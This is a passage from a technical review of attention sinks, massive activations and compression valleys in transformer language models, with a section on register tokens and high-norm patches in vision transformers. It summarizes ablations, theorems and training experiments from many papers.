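For example, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In the text they plotted, BOS had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. The head therefore strongly changes the vector of a token that follows an apostrophe and hardly changes the others.

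Sinks also vary with the text, as expected if they act as a switch. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, ran 20,000 educational web texts through Pythia 410M and compared the texts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks. The two groups differed mainly in the middle and last layers.

Barbero and colleagues themselves explain sinks at the level of the whole network. Attention averages tokens, and repeated averaging over many layers can make all tokens alike. They bound how far a small change to token $i$ in the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

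$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $v_j^{(L)}$ is token $j$'s vector after layer $L$, $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of the attention weights between two tokens over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so a change to a later token never affects it, and attention to the first token cannot pass that change on. More attention to the sink therefore leaves less for the paths that spread the change.

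This is only an upper bound, so Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread through the layers. It spread much further when they left out BOS.

Leaving out BOS damages the model in general, which complicates the comparison. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first place. When they then removed it, the sink ratio fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900). Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from this general damage.

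Larger models should need more protection from mixing, and they do have more sinks. The share of heads that gave BOS at least 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. But the same trend would appear if larger models had more specialized heads, each inactive most of the time.

The two explanations are compatible, since a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also mixes no information between tokens. They differ over whether sinks help by letting a head do nothing when it finds no match or by keeping the network's token representations distinct.

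*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. If the first token kept its normal content, every head attending to it would copy that content into the rest of the text. The paper reports that sinks can return without massive activations once the sink token's value vector is removed. This suggests that a sink needs a token that is harmless to attend to, and that a massive activation is one way to make it harmless.

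### Nearby tokens, and whether the sink stores information

Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. In their models, heads with a sink attend mostly to tokens close to the query, apart from the sink itself. They also trained a model with the loss computed only at positions beyond 1,024, so it was never trained to predict from a short context. Its sink ratio was 13%, compared with 46% for the normal model, and perplexity was 10.1 for both.

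This result is some evidence against the over-mixing account. If sinks mainly prevented tokens from blending together in long texts, a model trained only on long contexts should have kept them. Barbero and colleagues did find more sinks in small models trained with longer maximum lengths, but those models also learned to predict from short contexts.

A sink lowers the attention weights of all other tokens by the same factor. This leaves the ratio between near and far tokens unchanged, so a sink cannot directly favour near ones. It helps keep attention local only when no nearby token matches, because the leftover attention then goes to the sink instead of to hundreds of distant tokens. In heads that match nearby tokens, favouring those tokens is therefore a special case of switching the head off.

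A rival view is that the sink holds information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two readings in the literature, that the sink is a null position and that it is a staging area where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models for images and text, mentions recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

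The first token in a language model's input cannot store information about the rest of the text, because later tokens cannot influence it. If that token is always BOS, its vector is the same for every text. A sink on a later full stop could store information about the words before it, and a sink in an image model could store information about the rest of the image if all the patches attend to one another.

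Chen and colleagues tested how much language models use any such information. They set entire sink tokens to zero and gave later layers fixed keys and values instead, averaged over 64 text samples. They also had to insert a fixed vector near the end of the network, because the step-down blocks would otherwise cancel a spike that was no longer there. In LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity went from 5.47 to 5.48 and average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks stayed at 62.44%. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 5.32 to 5.35 and accuracy fell from 66.89% to 65.84%. Almost all of the sinks' contribution to these models is therefore constant, though Mistral's drop in accuracy may reflect a small contribution that depends on the text.

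Shi and colleagues argue that the fixed direction of massive activations reduces the diversity of representations and constrains attention in later layers.

### Compression in the middle layers

Massive activations also change how the token vectors look as a group. Stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens in a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the entropy

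$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_m\sigma_m^2}$$

which is low when a few directions dominate. In many language models it drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

In six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, the entropy fell at the same layers where the norm of BOS jumped and sinks appeared. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the spike alone is enough to cause the fall. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector $x_0$, let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and token $i$. Then

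$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xu\rVert^2$ over unit vectors $u$. Choosing $u$ along $x_0$ gives $M+\alpha R$, which proves the lower bound.

For example, suppose BOS has length 1,000 and 999 other tokens each have length 1. Then $M$ is a million and $R$ is 999, so the first direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total. The entropy is at most about 0.02 bits, compared with almost 10 bits if 1,000 directions were equally strong.

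From this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues developed a theory that the network processes text in three phases. Early layers mix tokens broadly, middle layers compress them while sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine them for the next prediction. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors work best between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, whereas next-token prediction keeps improving towards the last layer.

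The theorem does not show that ordinary tokens lose information. Even if the 999 ordinary vectors in the example were all perpendicular to one another and to BOS, the entropy would still be about 0.02 bits. A compression valley measured with BOS included therefore largely measures the spike. The classifier results fit the theory, but middle layers might suit classification for other reasons. Compression follows from the spike however the heads use it, so it is compatible with every account of sinks.

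### A reference direction for feed-forward gates

The activations of ordinary tokens also share a constant component. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) averaged the normalized input to each feed-forward block over many texts, leaving out the first 16 positions of each. If $\bar h$ is this average, $w$ a hidden unit's input weights and $b$ its bias, the unit's average input is exactly $w\cdot\bar h + b$. In layer 10 of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, the median of $w\cdot\bar h$ was −1.23 and the median bias was −0.02. The shared average therefore keeps most units switched off by default, and the bias parameter contributes little.

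When Tuomi then removed each token's component along the average direction at that layer, the share of hidden units with an activation above 0.5 rose about ninefold, from 1% to nearly 10%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction raised that share by only 0.15 percentage points. Moving the component onto a random direction did almost as much harm as removing it, while moving it onto layer 18's average direction changed little, so the component's direction matters as well as its size. Removing the component at every measured layer from layer 6 on raised the loss by 4.75, which multiplies perplexity by more than 100.

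A prompt can produce a similar effect without any editing. When Tuomi fed Phi-2 a single token repeatedly, normalization shrank the shared component, and the fraction of layer 24 units with positive activation rose from 9% to 79%.

The finding extends to several model families but not to the two OPT models Tuomi tested, where a bias in the normalization step cancels the shared component. In Phi-2, the direction is largely unrelated to massive activations, with a cosine of between 0.04 and 0.17 to the first token's spike. In some models with SwiGLU blocks, however, the direction's largest channels are the spike channels. The finding is therefore not an alternative to the theories of sinks, but editing the spike channels in those SwiGLU models could disturb feed-forward gates as well as attention.

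### Zeroing the spike or fixing it at its mean

In the 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing them raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, and setting them to their means again changed nothing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

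Zeroing massive activations is so destructive because of RMSNorm. In the made-up vector with two channels at 1,000, zeroing those two raises each of the other 4,094 channels from 0.045 to 1 after normalization. The token then has an ordinary key and value, so all the heads that used it as a sink lose it at the same time.

The two results show that massive activations act as bias terms, which affect the output but do not depend on the input, like $b$ in a layer $y = Wx + b$. The model depends on their mean, and their deviation from that mean on a particular text has no measurable effect.

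The success of mean replacement is the less surprising of the two results. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B vary together by about 5.5%, and RMSNorm divides out a common factor. If both channels of the invented vector rise by 5.5%, they are still 45.2 after normalization. The variation that mean replacement removes therefore barely changes the normalized input to the later blocks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the spike from forming in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to BOS, while leaving the layer's attention output in place. The norm of BOS, normally at least a hundred times that of other tokens, stayed within twice theirs. The share of heads with a sink in the affected layers fell from the usual 85% to 100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The sinks in this trained model therefore depend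 on the spike, although models trained with some other designs have sinks without spikes.

Oh and colleagues found the same model's spike in the second layer, so the removal may have worked by changing the input that triggers the amplifier. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reduced compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

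### Models that tolerate zeroing

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the zero and mean tests on a much wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), with BOS before every text. They computed separate means for the first token and for later tokens because the spikes there differ greatly in size. The table shows some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text.

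| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mean replacement was harmless in all seven models, but the effect of zeroing ranged from total failure to a rise of 2.5%. The two Gemma-2 models responded differently, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict the effect. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. They found only a loose pattern, in which zeroing tends to do the most damage to models whose spikes rise steeply, stay level and then fall steeply.

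The measured effect of zeroing also depends on the text used for testing. Zeroing raised Falcon-2-11B's perplexity by 7.5% on Wikipedia articles but by 20% on books, from 9.87 to 11.86.

Some of the tolerance may come from how the test was done. Owen and colleagues zeroed the activations only at the layer where they first appear, but in Falcon-2-11B the largest activations grow in several steps across the middle layers. If later blocks rebuild the spike, the model loses the constant it provides for only a few layers. Zeroing the spike channels after every step would show whether Falcon-2-11B can do without massive activations.

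## Why training produces these features, and models trained without them

Researchers test whether a model has to develop spikes by training new models and changing one part of the setup at a time. Zeroing a spike in a trained model shows only whether that model depends on it.

Two groups have done this systematically. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained a series of Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of text. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They report using 100 billion tokens per model, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion.

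Both groups say a head has a sink if one token receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average in a text of 64 tokens. Gu and colleagues count only sinks on the first token, while Sun and colleagues count sinks anywhere in the first half of the text.

### When sinks appear

In Gu and colleagues' standard training run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became more common as training went on. With a lower learning rate, they appeared later and in fewer heads. When the group kept the number of steps the same but cut the amount of distinct text far enough, no sinks formed, and further tests showed that overfitting was not the reason.

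*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three larger models, each in the one-billion-parameter class. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the first sinks appeared after 20 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the way through training, in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13. Layer 2 had none until 2,516 billion tokens, about halfway through. In all three models, sinks began in the middle layers and spread outward. Layers below the block that creates the spike never receive it, which may be one reason the lowest layers form sinks late or not at all.

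Spikes and sinks both emerge during training, but they don't keep growing together. When Sun and colleagues doubled the amount of training text, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

### How the optimizer singles out channels

Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, gives every weight its own step size. If $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$ and $v_i$ a running average of the squared gradient, the weight changes by

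$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is steady at (1, 0.01). Adam moves both weights by the same amount, $\eta$. Now describe the same two weights along axes turned by 45 degrees. The gradient becomes (0.71, 0.70), and Adam again takes equal steps along both axes, but these add up to a step of $1.41\eta$ along the first of the original axes and nothing along the second. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both descriptions.

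Rotating every token's vector in the residual stream, and every weight matrix to match, would leave the model's predictions unchanged (once RMSNorm's learned scales are folded into the next matrix). So the architecture gives no reason for extreme values to sit in single channels instead of along some diagonal direction, but the Adam optimizer does. Su and colleagues report in their survey that Adam favours particular axes in the weight matrices and that the resulting spikes line up closely with sinks. OrthoAdam, a variant Kaul and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore takes Adam's steps in rotated coordinates.

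This accounts for the shape of the outliers, but not for the fact that one token in particular needs an unusual vector.

The optimizer's settings also affect these features. When Sun and colleagues switched off weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. A learning rate that was too low, or a running average of squared gradients that adapted too slowly, gave fewer sinks and worse perplexity. The researchers concluded that the sink ratio is a sign of healthy optimization, although in one of their runs, keeping the learning rate at its peak instead of letting it decay raised the ratio to 56.8% and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

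### Changing the architecture

The table shows a selection of the models that Sun and colleagues trained. Each differs from the baseline only in the part named.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
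| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Fixed gate on each attention channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

All of these models except the one with tiny heads predict text about equally well. Some have sinks and almost no spikes, one has few sinks and enormous spikes, and one has little of either. At this scale, a model needs neither feature to predict text well, at least as measured by perplexity.

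### Normalization before each block

The standard design, called pre-norm, normalizes a block's input but not its output, so a block can add a value of any size to the residual stream.

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm after the block:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big)$$

When RMSNorm is applied to each block's output in a model with 4,096 channels, no entry of that output can exceed 64, ignoring learned scales. The model therefore can't build a spike in one step. To reach the baseline's largest activation of 3,818, at least 60 of the 64 blocks would have to put their entire output into the same channel. With this change, the largest activation dropped to 520.

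The QKNorm version applies the input normalization only to the queries and keys. This change nearly eliminated spikes, so Sun and colleagues infer that spikes serve mainly to influence the queries and keys.

DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each channel separately. A huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others, so a spike would serve no purpose, and the model does not form one. The model still has more attention sinks than the baseline.

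Normalizing only after the blocks, as early transformers did, removes massive activations but doesn't stop them from forming. In such a model, Gu and colleagues found massive activations just before each normalization step and none just after it. The model's sink ratio was 13.5%, compared with 18.2% for their pre-norm model.

### Softmax weights that add up to one

Softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one has the most direct experimental support as a cause. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently. The sink ratio fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, the sink ratio rose to 30.2%. The normalization must therefore cause the sinks, not the exponential function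 inside the softmax.

The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the sigmoid lowered the sink ratio from 45.1% to 2.5% and massive activations did not form. The loss was slightly higher there, 3.10 instead of 3.07. (Sigmoid weights don't add up to one, so the group rescaled them to compute these ratios.)

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every head one extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The extra key became the sink in 73.3% of heads, the first token in none, and the model had no massive activations. When they replaced the zero vector with a fixed vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key, and the first token became the sink again in 25.9%. Attending to the extra key now added that fixed vector to the head's output, which made the key a poor sink. Softmax heads need a sink that leaves their output nearly unchanged, and the first token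 becomes that sink only when no better one is available.

### Head dimension and short contexts

Sun and colleagues expected attention heads with more dimensions to have more sinks, because a sink's key must be well separated from ordinary keys and a space with few dimensions has little room for that. As they increased the head dimension from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose at every step, from 4.1% to 46.0%.

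But larger heads also made the model better. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the product of head number and head dimension fixed. The ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256. But among the versions with a perplexity of 10.1 or 10.2, it varied only between 44.1% and 52.1%. Most of the rise therefore coincided with a difference in model quality.

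The evidence on context length is also less clear than it looks. Varying the maximum length between 256 and 4,096 tokens hardly changed the sink ratio, but the model trained only on long contexts had a low ratio, which is part of the case that sinks help with short-range prediction. The ratio fell further, to 5.8%, when Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions 2,048 to 6,144.

However, the sink ratio was measured on the first 64 tokens of a text, where these models never learned to predict anything. A head may ignore the first token when attending from position 50 but still use it as a sink from position 3,000. The low ratio is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, both for the short-range explanation and against the idea that sinks limit mixing in long texts.

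### Spikes as a response to concentrated gradients

RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so it is not obvious why training would make one token's vector so long. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (March 2026) proposed that the cause is in the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each internal value affected the loss.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient that arrives at a head's output for token $t$. The gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is then

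$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$. A sink collects gradients from nearly every later token. For example, suppose 1,000 later tokens have gradients with a common part $\mu$. If each gives the sink 90% of its attention, the sink's value vector receives $900\mu$. A token that gets 1% from each receives $10\mu$.

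A large activation reduces this pressure. On the way back through RMSNorm, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the vector that went in:

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert \le \frac{\max_c|\gamma_c|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of RMSNorm, $\gamma_c$ is the learned scale of channel $c$, and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root-mean-square of the entries of $x$. For the invented token with two channels at 1,000 and 4,094 at 1, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is about 22, so if every $\gamma_c$ is 1, the gradient shrinks at least 22-fold. According to this account, sinks come first, and spikes grow because they keep the sink's gradients manageable.

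Chen and Yao trained models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and found what the account predicts. Value gradients had a sharp peak at the first token, and the attenuation in RMSNorm was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the activation. They then trained models in which each value vector passes through an extra step, V-scale:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

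Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as a sink's, shrink further, as do the gradients that flow back through them. The new models kept their sinks but had clearly smaller spikes and a slightly lower validation loss.

But V-scale also changes the forward pass, which allows another explanation. If massive activations serve mainly to make the sink's value vector negligible, a step that shrinks small value vectors would make those activations less useful, so we would expect smaller spikes under either explanation.

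The model trained only on long contexts is also hard to reconcile with the gradient account. Under that account, spikes should be small where sinks are rare, but this model had few measured sinks and the largest activation in the table. The account could still be right if the model has sinks at later positions, which the 64-token measurement would miss.

### Sinks with and without spikes

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the spike from forming in LLaMA3 8B, all sinks in the affected layers disappeared. Yet the QKNorm model, whose largest activation is only 92, has nearly as many sinks as the baseline. These results are compatible because the first comes from blocking the spike in a model already trained with it, while the second comes from a model trained with QKNorm.

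LLaMA3 8B depends on the spike, although its architecture does not require it. Its heads learned their query and key matrices while the spike was present, and these fixed weights can't adapt when it is removed. In a model that can't form large spikes, the query and key matrices develop together with whatever else distinguishes the first token.

A proof by Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, shows what a sink does require. Let $z_0$ be the normalized vector of the first token and $z_i$ those of the others. A head can make all the other tokens prefer the first one if

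$$z_0\cdot z_i \le 0 \quad\text{for all } i$$

that is, if the first token's vector points away from all the others, or is at least perpendicular to them. The condition concerns direction and says nothing about extreme values. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that it held for every token they tested.

A spike is an easy way to meet this condition, because almost nothing but the spike channels remains after normalization. A model can also meet it without a spike. The first token attends only to itself, so the model can give it a distinctive direction regardless of the text that follows. Sun and colleagues found from the attention patterns of their DynamicTanh model that it still used the first token as a stable reference point.

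Trained models also differ in how they form sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components behind GPT-2's sinks and reports that each is unnecessary in at least one other model that has sinks. Someone editing a model therefore can't assume that what protects the sink in one model will protect it in another.

### Whether softmax attention needs sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax model to have a sink. In the task analysed, each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token among others with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the token vectors after BOS, up to and including the trigger. It must output zero at every other position. Gemma's apostrophe head works in a similar way.

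For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem says that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the attention to BOS at every position other than the trigger approaches 100%. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some position without a trigger gives a fair share of its attention to ordinary tokens.
2. The output there must be zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero. They can't simply cancel one another, because the output must also be zero right after BOS, where there is nothing to cancel with.
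3. At the trigger, the model has to reproduce the average of such tokens, using the same value matrix. If their value vectors are close to zero, the information is gone.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink by using ReLU attention, where the attention weights can all be zero. Consistent with these results, small models trained with softmax developed strong sinks, while those trained with ReLU gave BOS almost no attention.

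Súkeník and colleagues object that this proof relies on a strong assumption about which pairs of tokens can occur at the start of a sequence. Their theorem, from May 2026, takes positions into account and covers a broader class of tasks. It applies to a head that must output zero for some tokens and copy an earlier token for others. If BOS has a value vector of zero and certain geometric conditions hold, the tokens that require a zero output must attend entirely to BOS. Súkeník and colleagues found that the conditions held in the pretrained models they checked.

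A head can avoid mixing tokens without outputting zero, by having each token attend to itself. In GPT-2 medium, 6% of heads give at least 40% of their attention to the token itself, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

Sinks are more common than this pattern because they usually need smaller weights. In a simplified case with $T$ tokens after BOS, all perpendicular to one another, the cost under weight decay is

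$$\text{sink: } \kappa\sqrt{T+1},\qquad \text{self-attention: } \kappa\,(T+1)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the head must attend. With 1,024 tokens including BOS, the sink is 32 times cheaper. The reason is that a sink needs only one direction that all queries share, whereas self-attention needs a separate match for each token.

If sinks form partly because weight decay penalizes them only lightly, more weight decay should produce more sinks, and up to a point it does. In Gu and colleagues' models, the sink ratio rose from 15.2% without weight decay to 41.1% at a setting of 0.5, but stronger settings ruined training. Since sinks also form without weight decay, this low penalty can't be the whole explanation.

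These theorems are consistent with the gated models, which have few sinks and normal perplexity. The proofs cover heads that can produce a zero only by choosing where to attend. An input-dependent gate multiplies the output by a number that can be near zero for one token and near one for the next, so the head can produce a near-zero output wherever it attends. A fixed gate can't do this because it applies the same scaling to every token, and the model with fixed gates kept its sinks. Ran-Milo explicitly exempts gated attention from the claim that sinks are necessary.

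So a plain softmax head needs a sink if it sometimes has to output nothing. Only experiments can show how many heads in a language model have to do this. Neither theorem implies that sinks need massive activations.

Based on this result, Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to BOS while keeping the softmax may weaken the head's ability to do nothing, or may cause a new sink to form elsewhere. Training experiments show that sinks can move easily. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink ratio was 14.1% for the second token and 2.0% for the first.

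### Learned sinks and gates in current models

Some developers now build the function of the sink into the architecture. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives each head a learned sink parameter $b$, an idea that goes back to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller to add one to the softmax denominator. With scores $s_j$, the attention weights become

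$$\tilde a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The weights now add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to no token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals ordinary softmax attention multiplied by the same gate that a sink token provides, with $b$ in place of the sink token's score. Because $b$ has no value vector, the model doesn't need to make any token harmless to attend to.

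Unlike the score of a real sink token, $b$ does not depend on the query, so a head might still benefit from using the first token as well. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) examines how sinks develop from layer to layer in both gpt-oss and Qwen2.5, which suggests that the learned parameter has not completely removed them from gpt-oss.

Gated attention is the main alternative. Qiu and colleagues introduced its current form in 2025, which multiplies the attention output by a sigmoid of the token's own vector. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* summarizes their results for a 15-billion-parameter model. With gating, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. On RULER, a test of long-context use, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared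 with 31.7 for the ungated model.

Researchers disagree about why gates improve models. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* contrasts work that credits the added nonlinearity and sparsity with work that credits the reduction in sinks and massive activations.

Gating does not always remove the sink. When all heads in Qiu and colleagues' model shared the same gate values, activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with a single gate per token, which left a sink ratio of 31.2% and a largest activation of 316. Different heads need to switch off at different tokens, which a shared gate doesn't allow.

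The 4.8% in the best version is still more than an equal split would give. If every token in a 1,000-token text divided its attention evenly, the first token would receive less than 1% on average. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating substantially weakened first-token sinks in models with the architecture of Pythia 410M, but does not report that gating eliminated them.

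The effect of gating may also depend on scale. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested gating in models with about one million parameters and could not reproduce the effect. In the same models, changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that gating in vision transformers eliminated sinks that let a head do nothing, but it increased sinks that spread shared information across the image. A gate therefore replaces only the first of these functions.

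The large Chinese model Kimi K3 combines gating with a design that has fewer layers where sinks are likely to form. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax, and the other 24 use gated attention. Its developers report benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens, but no measurements of attention to the first token.

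## Register tokens in vision transformers

Gates and learned sink parameters change the attention formula so that a head no longer needs a sink token in order to do nothing. Vision researchers have mostly kept the formula and added register tokens to the input instead.

Most vision transformers have a class token in addition to the patch tokens, and its final vector is used as a summary of the image. Every token can attend to every other, so any patch token can collect information from the whole image.

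### Patches that lose their own content

Darcet and colleagues came across the problem through object discovery. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labelled examples by comparing patches, worked well with DINO, a 2021 model trained on unlabelled images. It worked poorly with DINO's successor, DINOv2, although DINOv2's features were good for segmentation and depth estimation. The models' attention maps also differed, with DINO's class token attending mainly to objects and DINOv2's also attending strongly to a few scattered spots in the background.

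These spots were patches whose tokens had unusually large norms. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The high-norm patches separated from the others around layer 15 of 40, and this happened only after the first third of training. At the input they closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information about the image.

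Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. They froze the vision transformer and trained a linear model to predict something from a single token's output vector.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
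| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The token for a high-norm patch contains less information about the patch's location and pixels than an ordinary patch's token does, but far more about what the image shows. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models detect redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image.

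### Which models have high-norm patches

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches in only the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2. They also found them in smaller versions of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, so size cannot be the only factor. They could not determine which part of training causes these patches.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on more models. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 and found high-norm patches in several small models, but not in the small and base versions of DINOv2. In two of the smaller models, a medium DeiT-III and the base OpenCLIP, image classification was about 10 percentage points more accurate with high-norm patches than with ordinary ones.

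The pattern does not hold in hierarchical vision transformers, which process an image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT-b2, the position of high-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly, but classification was less accurate with them than with ordinary tokens (63.5% against 69.3%). A large norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a token holds global information.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a spot in the attention map need not have a high norm in the output. The large DINOv2 model has such spots, but its output norms look much cleaner, possibly because of the layer they measured. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the largest patch norm in the same model drops in the last layer, so they looked for high-norm patches one layer earlier.

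### Training with blank tokens

Darcet and colleagues then trained new models with registers. Each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image, and the model discards the register at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. The Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model, had already used similar tokens.

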